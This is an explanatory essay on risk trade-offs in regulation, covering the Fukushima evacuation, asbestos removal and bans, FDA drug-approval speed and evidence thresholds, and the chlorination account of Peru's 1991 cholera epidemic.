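Both studies test whether the safety gained was worth the money. A measure can fail that test and still prevent more deaths than it causes, so neither result shows that the evacuation caused a net loss of life. Both results also depend on the assumed risk of small radiation doses and the value assigned to a year of life. Kasperski, Kuchinskaya and Josephson published an objection to the J-value study, and a *Reply* (2018) followed in the same journal.

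The University of Bristol's press release about the research, *Homes should not be abandoned after a big nuclear accident*, also went further than the paper. It suggests that few people, if any, should have to leave home after such an accident. A reader could easily conclude that people should have stayed home on 12 March, but the paper's finding does not support that because it concerns relocation, which the paper defines as a long-term or permanent move.

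### What could anyone know that week?

Studies of how much radiation evacuees avoided base their estimates on the release that actually happened. Nobody knew how large that release would be when the government ordered the 20 km evacuation on 12 March. A hydrogen explosion had damaged one reactor building that day, and two more explosions followed, on 14 and 15 March.

It is hard to judge the evacuation without hindsight. According to an article by GEPR (2012), an energy-policy site, rescuers did not learn for two days that patients remained at Futaba Hospital, about 4 km south-west of the plant, and many patients died because of the long journey and poorly equipped shelters. The article argues that the hospital had no urgent need to evacuate because the wind was blowing to the north-west. But a doctor there could not know which way the wind would blow during the next release. The article's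 stronger argument is that leaving patients without care was more dangerous than a low dose of radiation.

Whether evacuation is the better choice depends heavily on the chance of a larger release, as a rough calculation shows. At a dose of 100 mSv, residents and staff of the three nursing homes in Minamisoma would lose 5,800 person-days of life in total. If the loss rises in proportion to the dose, staying does as much harm as the hurried move at an average dose of about 175 mSv. Suppose the managers thought there was a one-in-five chance of a release that would give everyone 1,000 mSv, and otherwise almost nothing. The average would be 200 mSv, so leaving would be better, even before counting radiation sickness. If they put the chance at one in 20, the average would be 50 mSv, and staying would be better. An order to leave can therefore be reasonable even if it turns out to take away more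 days of life than it saves.

Murakami and colleagues criticized the lack of preparation rather than the homes' decision to leave, which was made when the state of the reactors was unclear, medical supplies were uncertain and nobody had planned how to move the residents. Without having to predict a release, a home can arrange in advance where its residents will go, who will travel with them and how their medical records and drugs will reach the new staff. These arrangements reduce the harm of moving whether or not the evacuation proves necessary, so better preparation can be a risk-superior option. The home in Minamisoma that had no measurable rise in deaths gives some reason to think that a safer move was possible even in March 2011.

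Japan rewrote its nuclear emergency guidelines after the accident. Most people between about 5 and 30 km from a plant are now supposed to shelter indoors first and leave if measured radiation is high enough to require it. Patients whom a journey would endanger can wait in a building with radiation protection until staff have arranged a safe transfer. In 2015, Murakami and colleagues found that the government's planning still gave too little thought to medical care during and after an evacuation. Sheltering patients also requires enough food, medicine and power for the wait, and enough nurses willing to stay with them.

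## Does removing asbestos from buildings raise exposure to it?

The owner of a building that contains asbestos can leave it in place or disturb it by removing it. Removal exposes the workers who do it. Whether it also raises exposure for everyone else in the building depends mostly on how well the workers do the job. The few field measurements suggest that careful removal need not leave the air worse than before, but careless removal can contaminate rooms that were safe.

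Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into thin, durable fibres. They resist heat, so builders sprayed them on steel beams as fireproofing, wrapped them around pipes and mixed them into cement, tiles and plaster. The main danger comes from breathing the fibres, because some lodge deep in the lungs, where the body cannot easily break them down. Decades later they can cause scarring, lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs and other organs. EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) adds cancers of the ovary and larynx, and notes that the risk is greater for people first exposed when young, which is one reason asbestos in schools caused so much alarm.

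Most asbestos products hold their fibres in a strong binder such as cement and release few while intact. Sprayed coatings and pipe insulation are more dangerous because some crumble easily. Drilling, sawing or scraping can free fibres from either kind, and removal crews have to do a lot of scraping.

### From removal to management

In 1986 the US Congress passed the Asbestos Hazard Emergency Response Act (AHERA), which made schools inspect for asbestos and plan how to manage it. Schools could repair, seal or enclose the material, but many chose to remove it.

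In a 1991 advisory, which EPA (2015) repeats, EPA warned that removing asbestos was often not a building owner's best option and that improper removal could create a danger where none had existed. It described the risk to most building occupants as very low. EPA required removal only to protect the public during demolition or renovation. Owners were to leave sound material in place and monitor it.

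Measurements of ordinary indoor air support that advice. *Exposure to airborne asbestos in buildings* (1992) analysed 2,892 air samples from 315 schools, offices, homes and other buildings, and found an average of 0.02 asbestos structures per millilitre. A "structure" can be a single fibre or a clump, and the count includes pieces too short for an ordinary microscope to show. All the buildings were involved in lawsuits over exposure, and plaintiffs had no reason to pick the cleanest ones, so the average probably does not understate the level in typical buildings. The paper concluded that its results matched an earlier EPA survey, which had found very low levels whatever the condition of the asbestos material.

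An average can hide short periods of much higher exposure, however. When the Health Effects Institute, an American research body, convened a panel to review the evidence, it asked about these peaks, typical levels, and how well removal and other control measures worked, according to its *Asbestos in Public and Commercial Buildings*. The peaks matter most for people who work on the building. A later EPA review of indoor air excluded samples taken during renovation and maintenance, because that work often causes exposures much higher than those of typical occupants.

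### What happens to the air during a removal

In a well-run removal, the crew seals the work area with plastic sheeting and uses fans to keep its air pressure low, so that air leaks in rather than out. They wet the material to hold down dust, wear respirators and wash before they leave. Someone then tests the air before the occupants return.

AHERA allows schools to use the Z-test, a statistical test that a work area passes if its air does not contain significantly more asbestos than the air outside the area. *Airborne asbestos levels measured before, during, and after abatement* applied this test to three university buildings after crews had removed asbestos fireproofing. All three would have passed when the work area was compared with the rest of the building, but only two when it was compared with outdoor air.

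Air in a work area can match air elsewhere in the building and still contain more asbestos than the air outdoors, because the rest of the building may have had asbestos in its air before the removal or received fibres that escaped during it. Three buildings are too few to show how often removals go wrong, and none of these jobs was subject to the AHERA rules.

Removal workers' exposure depends heavily on the task. In measurements of removal crews, the amount of asbestos workers breathed in varied widely among those stripping it from dry walls but was similar among those lifting floor tiles. An average for all removal workers can therefore mislead someone planning a particular job.

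*Asbestos Think Again*, by the American campaign group EWG, cites press accounts of unsafe and even fraudulent removal work and calls such practices "rampant" in the industry. Press accounts cannot show what share of removals is done badly, because removals that go well rarely make the news. But the group wanted asbestos banned, so it had no obvious motive to discredit removal.

### The case for taking it out

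Leaving asbestos in place works only if it stays undamaged and people know where it is. *Asbestos in Buildings*, a page by the Teamsters, an American trade union, cites an EPA estimate that about 20% of public and commercial buildings contain asbestos, and that about two-thirds of those have some that is damaged. By that estimate, roughly one in eight public and commercial buildings contains damaged asbestos.

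The American Public Health Association (2020) argues that leaving asbestos in place does not keep people from breathing it. Planned work such as repairs, remodelling and demolition disturbs it, and so do fires, storms and burst water mains, which owners can't control. The association says that asbestos in buildings is partly why American firefighters get cancer at twice the rate of the public, and that teachers are developing mesothelioma. The firefighters' cancer rate is weak evidence, since smoke contains many other carcinogens. The teachers' cases are stronger evidence because mesothelioma has few known causes besides asbestos, although cases alone do not show how large the risk is.

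Maintenance workers have the strongest claim to removal. An electrician who drills into a ceiling may not know it contains asbestos, and if he doesn't know, he won't wear a respirator. An asbestos register helps only if it is accurate and someone shows it to him before every job, even after the building changes owners. Leaving the asbestos in place also passes the cost and danger of removal to whoever has the building when it is renovated or demolished.

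European legislators have disagreed about whether to require removal. In 2022 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee called for asbestos to be removed from British public and commercial buildings within 40 years. The government declined to set a deadline and kept its policy of leaving asbestos in good condition where it is and managing it. In 2019 the Dutch Senate voted down a ban on asbestos roofs, which weather outdoors, after a dispute about whether the health benefit justified the cost to owners.

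### When does removal pay off?

A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Assume that harm is proportional to the total amount of asbestos people breathe:

*Total exposure = people × hours × fibres per millilitre of air*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a school has 500 occupants who each spend 1,000 hours a year in air with 0.0002 asbestos fibres per millilitre. Two maintenance workers each spend 20 hours a year disturbing the asbestos, and breathe 1 fibre per millilitre while they do. Removing it takes ten workers 400 hours each, while the occupants are away. If the removal is done well, the workers breathe 0.01 fibres per millilitre through their respirators. If it is done badly, they breathe 0.1, and for a year after the occupants return, the air has ten times as many fibres as it did before the removal.

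| | Occupants | Maintenance workers | Removal workers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in place, each year | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |
| Good removal, once | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad removal, once | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 1,400 |

On these numbers, the good removal makes up for the workers' exposure in less than four months, and the bad one takes ten years. Each maintenance worker also breathes 100 times as much asbestos in a year as each occupant, a difference that isn't visible in the totals. Warning these workers before they drill could prevent much of the 40, even with the asbestos left in place.

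If someone will have to take the asbestos out before demolition anyway, it is also a mistake to count the removal workers' whole exposure against removal. Only the added risk counts, as with the clean-up workers discussed earlier. The choice is often between removal now and removal later. If the school will close in five years, leaving the asbestos until then adds 700 units, and a bad removal from the empty building adds only the workers' 400, because no pupils come back to the dirty air. Waiting therefore adds 1,100 units in all, compared with 1,400 for a bad removal today. If the school will stay open for another 20 years, waiting adds 3,200 units, so even a bad removal today is better.

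The case for delaying removal is strongest when the material is sound, the building has few years left and local contractors do poor work. It is weakest when the material is crumbling above a busy corridor. Supervising removal well is close to a risk-superior option, since it protects both workers and occupants.

### Asbestos brakes and the 1991 ruling

Banning new asbestos products does not disturb old ones, but people have to use substitutes. EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule, and in July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency* (1991).

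Wiener cites the ruling to illustrate a risk that the ban might have created. Asbestos was considered the ideal lining for car brakes, so banning it to prevent cancer could have led to more deaths on the roads. The judges faulted EPA for failing to study this possibility and for paying too little attention to whether the substitutes were toxic. Replacing cancers among mechanics with deaths in crashes would be a risk transformation.

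The worry was reasonable when EPA was writing the rule. Acceptable alternatives to asbestos linings were not fully developed until the 1980s, and EPA had convened a panel of brake engineers in December 1986 to discuss the safety of these alternatives. Replacement parts posed a harder problem than new cars, because a carmaker can design a new braking system around a new lining, but a replacement lining has to fit the system an old car already has.

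Carmakers later abandoned asbestos without the ban. By 2024, EPA estimated that only about 1,800 sets of asbestos brakes or linings entered the country each year, or 0.002% of the replacement market. Alternatives were readily available for about $5 more per brake. The fear that cars would have no practical substitute turned out to be wrong.

It is harder to tell whether the new linings caused any extra crashes. A brake's price and availability do not show how quickly it stops an old car. Road deaths per mile fell during the changeover, but cars also gained airbags and drivers wore seat belts more often, so the trend could hide a small harm. Crash data could likewise hide a small loss of adult lives from weaker airbags.

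The benefit of removing asbestos from brakes is uncertain too. More than 15 studies found no increase in asbestos-related disease from mechanics' work with brakes and gaskets, but plaintiffs' court filings and some health surveys point to thousands of diagnoses a year among car workers. EPA judged the risk to mechanics unreasonable. The slow, voluntary switch away from asbestos also created a hazard, because many mechanics believed asbestos was already gone and took no precautions. Imports of asbestos brake material were still worth over $120 million a year in the early 2000s.

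The brake argument was only part of the reason the ban fell. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) traces the ruling to EPA's failure to show that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way to control the risk, a test that Congress abolished in 2016. Nakayama (1992) records that environmentalists immediately took the decision as proof that the law behind the ban was inadequate, and according to Rothschild (2024), EPA came to treat its power to ban chemicals under that law as unusable.

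### Where the American ban stands

EPA tried again in March 2024 with a rule against chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American firms still imported or used. The rule bans chrysotile in brakes, gaskets and chlorine production, with phased deadlines. Brakes already on vehicles on 25 November 2024 may stay there, according to the rule's text as reproduced by J. J. Keller (2024).

Whether converting the chlorine plants is worthwhile can depend heavily on side effects. EPA valued preventing the cancers it could count at only about $6,000 a year, because so few people were still exposed, though it could not put a figure on several other uses and illnesses. Converting the plants would also save electricity, and the resulting fall in air pollution could be worth millions of dollars a year, perhaps hundreds of times the value of preventing the cancers EPA counted. EPA estimated that the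 net effect on the industry would range from a saving of $1 million a year to a cost of $43 million, depending on the discount rate and the price of a by-product.

In June 2025 EPA told the court that it planned to reconsider parts of the rule, but the next month it dropped the plan and said it would defend the ban (Star Tribune, *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*, 2025). On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenges from industry and health groups because none of them had shown that the rule harmed them or their members. The ban therefore remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it was lawful (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026).

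That question could return. In September 2026, another panel of the same court threw out EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026) compares the decision with the 1991 ruling for its possible effect on chemical regulation. The 2024 ban does not cover asbestos already in walls and ceilings, which EPA is dealing with separately.

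## Does slow drug approval cost more lives than it saves?

A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and that it works before selling it in the United States. The target risk is that patients take a harmful or useless drug. The countervailing risk is that patients die while a good drug is still in testing or review, or because the cost of testing kept a company from developing it.

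Drug trials take years, and the FDA's review of the evidence they produce adds months. The rule that a company must prove efficacy as well as safety makes trials larger and stops some drugs from being developed. The faster reviews that began in the 1990s probably saved more years of life than they took away. Whether the efficacy rule saves lives on balance is unsettled. The amount of evidence a trial should supply depends on how deadly the disease is.

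### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies whose mothers took it early in pregnancy. It never went on sale in the United States, because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, judged that the manufacturer had not tested it adequately. Some American women still took it, because the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision, and doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. Seidman reported in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) that 1,200 American doctors had received over 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten deformed babies were born to women who got it from American sources.

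Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people. The law also removed the time limit on the FDA's decision and required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug was effective.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) traces that last requirement to Senate hearings that began in 1959, where witnesses complained that companies were selling dubious new drugs at high prices. The requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked as a sedative, but the thalidomide scandal gave the bill the support it needed to pass. The paperwork grew quickly. One company's application for a new drug ran to 27 pages in 1938, and its application for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968 ran to about 72,000.

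A regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug (a *false positive*) or by keeping out a good one (a *false negative*). As with airbags, the victims of a false positive are easier to see. Doctors could identify the thalidomide children, but the family of a patient who dies because a drug wasn't approved may never learn that the drug existed. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for blocking thalidomide, while an official who approves a good drug a year sooner saves people who don't know that a delay would have killed them.

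Which error is worse depends on what the drug treats. An FDA lawyer told Seidman that if "thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on the market today".

### What did the 1962 law cost?

The economist Peltzman counted new drugs, meaning those with a chemical formula nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To see whether the number would have fallen without the law, he built a model that predicted new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted the model to the years up to 1962 and used it to predict the years after. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

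The model extrapolates from only 15 years of data. Drug introductions had also fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, though the model accounts for nearly all of that fall.

A comparison with Britain gives some independent support. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the two countries and found that the United States had fallen well behind. Critics used the term *drug lag* for the late arrival, or absence, of drugs that doctors elsewhere already use. In 1960–61 American companies introduced 1.13 new drugs for every one introduced in Britain, but by 1966–71 the ratio had fallen to 0.52. A worldwide shortage of discoveries would have affected both countries, so it cannot easily explain the change. But Seidman points out that the lag may have been good or bad for Americans, depending on what the missing drugs were worth.

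Peltzman also tried to measure how much money was wasted on ineffective drugs before the 1962 law. He reasoned that if advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless new drugs, they would have prescribed them less once they found out. He therefore compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later. It had hardly changed, so he concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent. He estimated that the law saved patients about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition.

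This argument works only if doctors find out within four years that a drug is useless. Seidman observes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Some patients get better whatever they take, so a doctor could go on prescribing a worthless drug for years. Steady demand might therefore mean either that the drugs worked or that nobody had noticed they didn't. Peltzman also checked his results against expert ratings of the drugs and reached the same conclusion, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

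His estimates are also in dollars, most of which don't represent deaths. For safety, he made a separate, rougher comparison of a delayed breakthrough and a prevented disaster. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (1973), he put the cost of delaying a drug like streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, at about $1 billion. He valued preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing at about $100 million, and he thought the delay was at least as likely as the disaster. By those figures, extra testing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten disasters for every breakthrough it delays. Seidman calls the comparison highly speculative, since nobody knew how often either event would occur or how to put a price on death and disease.

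Unlike the streptomycin example, which was hypothetical, the Covid-19 vaccines are a real case, and one where the regulator avoided the delay. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of the vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The people who would have died during a longer wait were unusually easy to imagine, because newspapers printed the number of deaths every day. Few drugs treat a disease that is spreading so fast, so approving them as quickly would usually bring much smaller benefits.

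### Did faster reviews make drugs less safe?

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies a fee for each application, in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

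The fees are a better test of the effect of review speed than the 1962 law, because they shortened the review without changing what a company had to prove. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 14 months sooner prevents nearly 1,200 more. But hurried reviewers may miss a danger in the data.

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated that the drugs companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons caused a loss of at most about 56,000 years. They call this second figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. They published a later version as *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008).

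The gain from faster approval looks at least three times as large as the loss, but the researchers estimated it by converting the economic gain to patients and companies into years of life, not by counting people who lived longer. Philipson and Sun put the economic gain at $18–31 billion, which implies a conversion rate of about $100,000 per year of life. They put the safety cost at $5.6–16.6 billion at most, and the top of that range implies a rate of nearly $300,000. At $300,000, the lower estimate of the gain falls to 60,000 years of life, barely more than the 56,000 lost. The upper bound on the loss also omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Still, its assumptions about withdrawn drugs are so harsh that a net benefit remains the most likely result.

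Review deadlines may also create risks. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. One was the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Drugs that the FDA approved just before its review deadline proved less safe than those it approved well before or after it. If speed were the danger, the quickest approvals should have been the least safe. If the last-minute drugs were just harder to judge, those that took even longer should have had at least as many problems. The pattern suggests that reviewers sometimes approve a doubtful drug because time is running out. Letting them extend the deadline for such a drug would cause less delay than slowing every review.

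It is less clear that a longer review would have caught Vioxx's heart attack risk. Heart attacks are common among older people, who take many painkillers, so a modest increase in heart attacks is hard to detect without a large or long trial. Reviewing the same data for a few more months might have revealed nothing. To reduce that kind of risk, a regulator needs more evidence, gathered either before approval while patients wait or after approval while they take the drug.

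### How strict should the test be?

A trial usually has to meet a threshold of 2.5%, so a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more good ones. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the best threshold for 25 leading causes of death.

They began by putting a loss on each error, using a scale on which 0 is full health and 1 is death. If the FDA approves a useless drug, each patient loses 0.07 through side effects, a figure they took from national data on the harm done by medical treatment. If it rejects a good drug, each patient loses an amount equal to the severity of the disease:

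*Severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)*

Years lived with a disability count for more when the disability is worse. The weight is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer but only 0.05 for prostate cancer, because many men live with prostate cancer for a long time and doctors can treat it.

They then assumed that half the drugs in trials work. The expected loss per patient after the trial is therefore:

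*Expected loss = ½ × 0.07 × chance of approving a useless drug + ½ × severity × chance of rejecting a good drug*

The full model adds the harm done during the trial, both to volunteers who take a useless drug and to everyone who waits for a good one, so it can be used to set the trial's size and the threshold together. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group for pancreatic cancer and 2,414 for prostate cancer. At those sizes, the formula gives the following losses per 10,000 patients, where one unit is as bad as one death.

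| Disease and threshold | Good drugs rejected | Loss from useless drugs | Loss from rejecting good drugs | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, 2.5% | 19% | 9 | 680 | 689 |
| Pancreatic cancer, 27.9% | 1.2% | 98 | 44 | 142 |
| Prostate cancer, 2.5% | 0.9% | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Prostate cancer, 1.2% | 1.8% | 4 | 5 | 9 |

For pancreatic cancer, loosening the threshold from 2.5% to 27.9% adds 89 units of loss from approving useless drugs but removes 636 units from rejecting good ones. For prostate cancer, the best threshold is slightly stricter than the usual 2.5%. The working paper's best threshold is 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver, which has a severity score of 0.49, and 1.3% for diabetes, which has a score of 0.05. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic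 cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

The direction of these results is more believable than the exact numbers. The model assumes that a good drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but a real cancer drug may add only a few weeks of life. If a good drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best threshold for the same trial would be about 8%. The model also assumes that half of all drugs work. If only one in five did, the best threshold for the same trial would be about 14%. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that increasing the share from 50% to 60%, and adjusting the size of the trial to match, raises the threshold to 51.2%. They also use the same 0.07 for every drug, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. Changing any one of these assumptions leaves the threshold for pancreatic cancer well above 2.5%, but changing several at once might not.

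A looser threshold could also change which drugs companies decide to test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that earns money from an approved drug even if the drug doesn't work, and assumes that the final trials cost $50 million. A company that knows its drug is useless breaks even only if approval is worth $2 billion when the chance of passing by luck is 2.5%, but needs only $179 million when the chance is 27.9%. More useless drugs would then enter trials, making it less realistic to assume that half of the drugs tested work. The paper acknowledges that insurers' reluctance to pay, lawsuits and reputational damage discourage companies from testing drugs they know are useless.

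### Approving first and checking later

The FDA already accepts weaker evidence for some serious diseases. Under *accelerated approval*, which began in 1992, a company can get a drug approved by showing that it improves a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that should predict a real benefit. For example, the FDA might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial.

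Approving a drug based on a surrogate measure, before a confirmatory trial is finished, shortens the wait but moves part of the risk to the patients who take the drug in the meantime. If the trial takes three years, patients get an effective drug about three years sooner, but an ineffective one stays on sale for about three years. The trade is attractive for a deadly disease with no other treatment, and less so if the company is slow to finish the trial or the surrogate predicts survival poorly.

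Since the 1960s the FDA had normally asked for two convincing trials of a new drug, the second to check that the first was not a fluke. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one trial would now be the default for drugs in general, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Companies must add other supporting evidence, which can include data on how the drug works in the body, animal studies and results from similar drugs, according to BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026). The FDA can still demand a second trial.

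A useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial at the 2.5% threshold, but a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent trials. Requiring a second trial also means that more good drugs fail. If a good drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial, it has an 81% chance of passing both. Some companies may never start a second trial because of the cost, which Makary and Prasad put at $30–150 million for a single pivotal trial, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*.

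The new policy changes little for the deadliest diseases. Roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had needed only one study, and BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* gives 66% for 2024. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, supported the change but expected it to affect mainly drugs for common diseases. Those include some for which Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend more caution. Their best threshold for diabetes is 1.3%, between the 2.5% of one trial and the 0.06% of two. One larger trial with a threshold stricter than 2.5% would come closer to it than either policy. Deva Puranam, a former drug-industry executive who fears that the FDA will mistake outlier results for breakthroughs, similarly proposed a single trial that is larger, more diverse and more rigorous.

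Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, objected that he had worked on drugs that did very well in a first study and worse in a second. His examples show that a second trial can change the conclusion about a drug, but not how often this happens.

Some reforms might save time without giving up evidence. In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which can combine a trial's results with outside information. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that such designs can make trials smaller or shorter, and that the FDA wants more checking of the design beforehand in return. This could be a risk-superior option if the outside information is sound, but misleading information may lead a trial to the wrong conclusion sooner.

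The FDA has also offered one-month reviews to drugs that serve "national interests" and told its staff to use AI. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency was still short-handed in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before. User fees paid for reviewers, so the studies of those fees are a poor guide to very short reviews by a depleted staff. Makary's policies may not last, because the agency had an acting commissioner by December, as Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

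## Did fear of chlorinated water cause Peru's 1991 cholera epidemic?

In January 1991, Peru had an outbreak of cholera that became the first cholera epidemic in the Americas in the twentieth century. According to a popular account, Peruvian officials stopped chlorinating because American studies had linked chlorinated water to cancer, and cholera then spread through the untreated water. If the account is right, officials caused thousands of deaths by trying to avoid a small risk of cancer.

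The evidence is against the claim that fears about cancer from chlorinated water caused the epidemic, mainly because most of the affected cities had little chlorination to begin with. People in Peru probably did raise those fears, and there is good evidence that chlorination would have slowed the epidemic.

### How the story spread

The account goes back to a report by Christopher Anderson in *Nature* on 28 November 1991. A Japanese blog post, *ペルーで1991年に発生したコレラの大流行の原因に関しての「少数意見」のサポート* (2014), lists its title as "Cholera epidemic traced to risk miscalculation". *Risks Misjudged in Cholera Epidemic*, an unsigned article on the swimming-pool website PoolSolutions, summarises the report. Officials of the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) believed that a Chinese freighter had brought the bacteria to Lima's harbour in its bilge water. People probably caught cholera first from raw fish, and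 the bacteria then got into the water supply through old pipes and open wells. The article also says that Peruvian officials had stopped chlorinating many of Lima's wells because of studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The claim grew as people repeated it. The same article also blames a decision to stop chlorinating "much of the country's drinking water". Down To Earth's *Confronting cholera in Peru* (1992) says that many cities gave up chlorine. The journalist Michael Fumento wrote in Reason's *Dirty Water* (1996) that the government had greatly reduced the chlorine in the national supply. None of the three articles names an official, a date or a written order.

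Some people who repeated the story were fighting American regulation. Fumento used it against a 1994 EPA proposal to limit by-products in drinking water, and quoted a Peruvian congressman, Enrique Ghersi, who blamed the epidemic on "U.S. imperialism", by which he meant EPA's statements about chlorine. Fumento also co-wrote *Rachel's Folly*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute monograph against the campaign to phase out chlorine. A second article on the swimming-pool site is titled *Cholera Epidemic in U.S. Courtesy of EPA "Science"*.

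Their opponents also had a cause to promote, since Greenpeace wanted to eliminate all man-made chlorine compounds. It denied that fear of by-products had played any part in the epidemic. The Center for Effective Government's *Risk and Precaution Articles from Rachel's Newsletter* (2005) records that an environmental newsletter called the story an "urban legend" in August 2005. The most useful evidence therefore comes from people who studied Peru's water during the epidemic for reasons unrelated to this dispute.

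### Would chlorine have slowed the epidemic?

Peru reported 322,562 cholera cases and 2,909 deaths in 1991, according to *El cólera en las Américas en 1991*, a PAHO account by Brandling-Bennett, Eibel and Migliónico. New cases peaked in March at 20,000 a week. Cholera can kill half of the people who have profuse diarrhoea and get no treatment, but replacing the lost water and salts saves almost all of them. Fewer than 1% of the reported patients died, and Brandling-Bennett and colleagues estimate that Peru's health services prevented more than 40,000 deaths.

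The water supply in Trujillo, a northern city of about 626,000 people, was unchlorinated. By 31 March 1991 the province had recorded 16,400 suspected cases and 71 deaths. Investigators compared 46 patients with 65 people who had no symptoms and no sign of recent infection in their blood. In the three days before they fell ill, 58% of the patients had drunk unboiled water, compared with 28% of the healthy group.

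Ries, Vugia and colleagues (1992), in *Cholera in Piura, Peru*, studied a city of about 362,000 farther north, where 7,922 people fell ill within two months and the water had little or no chlorine. Cardenas, Saad and colleagues (1993), in *Waterborne Cholera in Riohacha, Colombia, 1992*, later focused on people who drank unchlorinated piped water.

These studies report *odds ratios*. An odds ratio of 3 for unboiled water means that the odds of having drunk it were three times as high among people with cholera as among people without cholera.

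| City | Exposure | Odds ratio | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trujillo | Unboiled water | 3.1 | 1.3–7.3 |
| Trujillo | Water from a container that people dipped their hands in | 4.2 | 1.2–14.9 |
| Trujillo | Going to a party | 3.6 | 1.1–11.1 |
| Piura | Unboiled water | 3.9 | 1.7–8.9 |
| Piura | Drinks from street vendors | 14.6 | 4.2–51.2 |
| Piura | Food from street vendors | 24.0 | 3.0–191 |
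| Piura | Drinks with ice | 4.0 | 1.1–18.3 |
| Riohacha | Unchlorinated piped water | 5.7 | 1.2–41.1 |

The studies were small, so their margins of error are wide and the ranking of the exposures is unreliable. But unsafe water was linked to cholera in all three cities, and it may also explain some of the risk from street vendors. Mujica, Seminario and colleagues, in *Investigación epidemiológica del Cólera en el Perú*, found that the ice in Piura's street drinks was made with water straight from the public supply, which was of poor quality.

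A rough formula turns an odds ratio into the share of cases that safe water might have prevented, assuming that the water really caused the extra illness:

*Share prevented = share of patients exposed × (odds ratio − 1) ÷ odds ratio*

For unboiled water in Trujillo, that is 58% × 2.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 39%. The result ranges from 13% to 50% across the margin of error for the odds ratio. Mujica and colleagues estimated the possible reduction from avoiding untreated water at about half.

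Chlorinating the supply would probably have prevented somewhat less than that, because much of the contamination happened after the water left the wells. In Trujillo, the average count of faecal bacteria was 1 in well water, 2 at the tap and 20 in the containers where families stored water. Some chlorine stays in the water and keeps killing bacteria on the way to the tap, though a large sewage leak can use it up. Treatments such as ultraviolet light lack this advantage because they work only at the plant.

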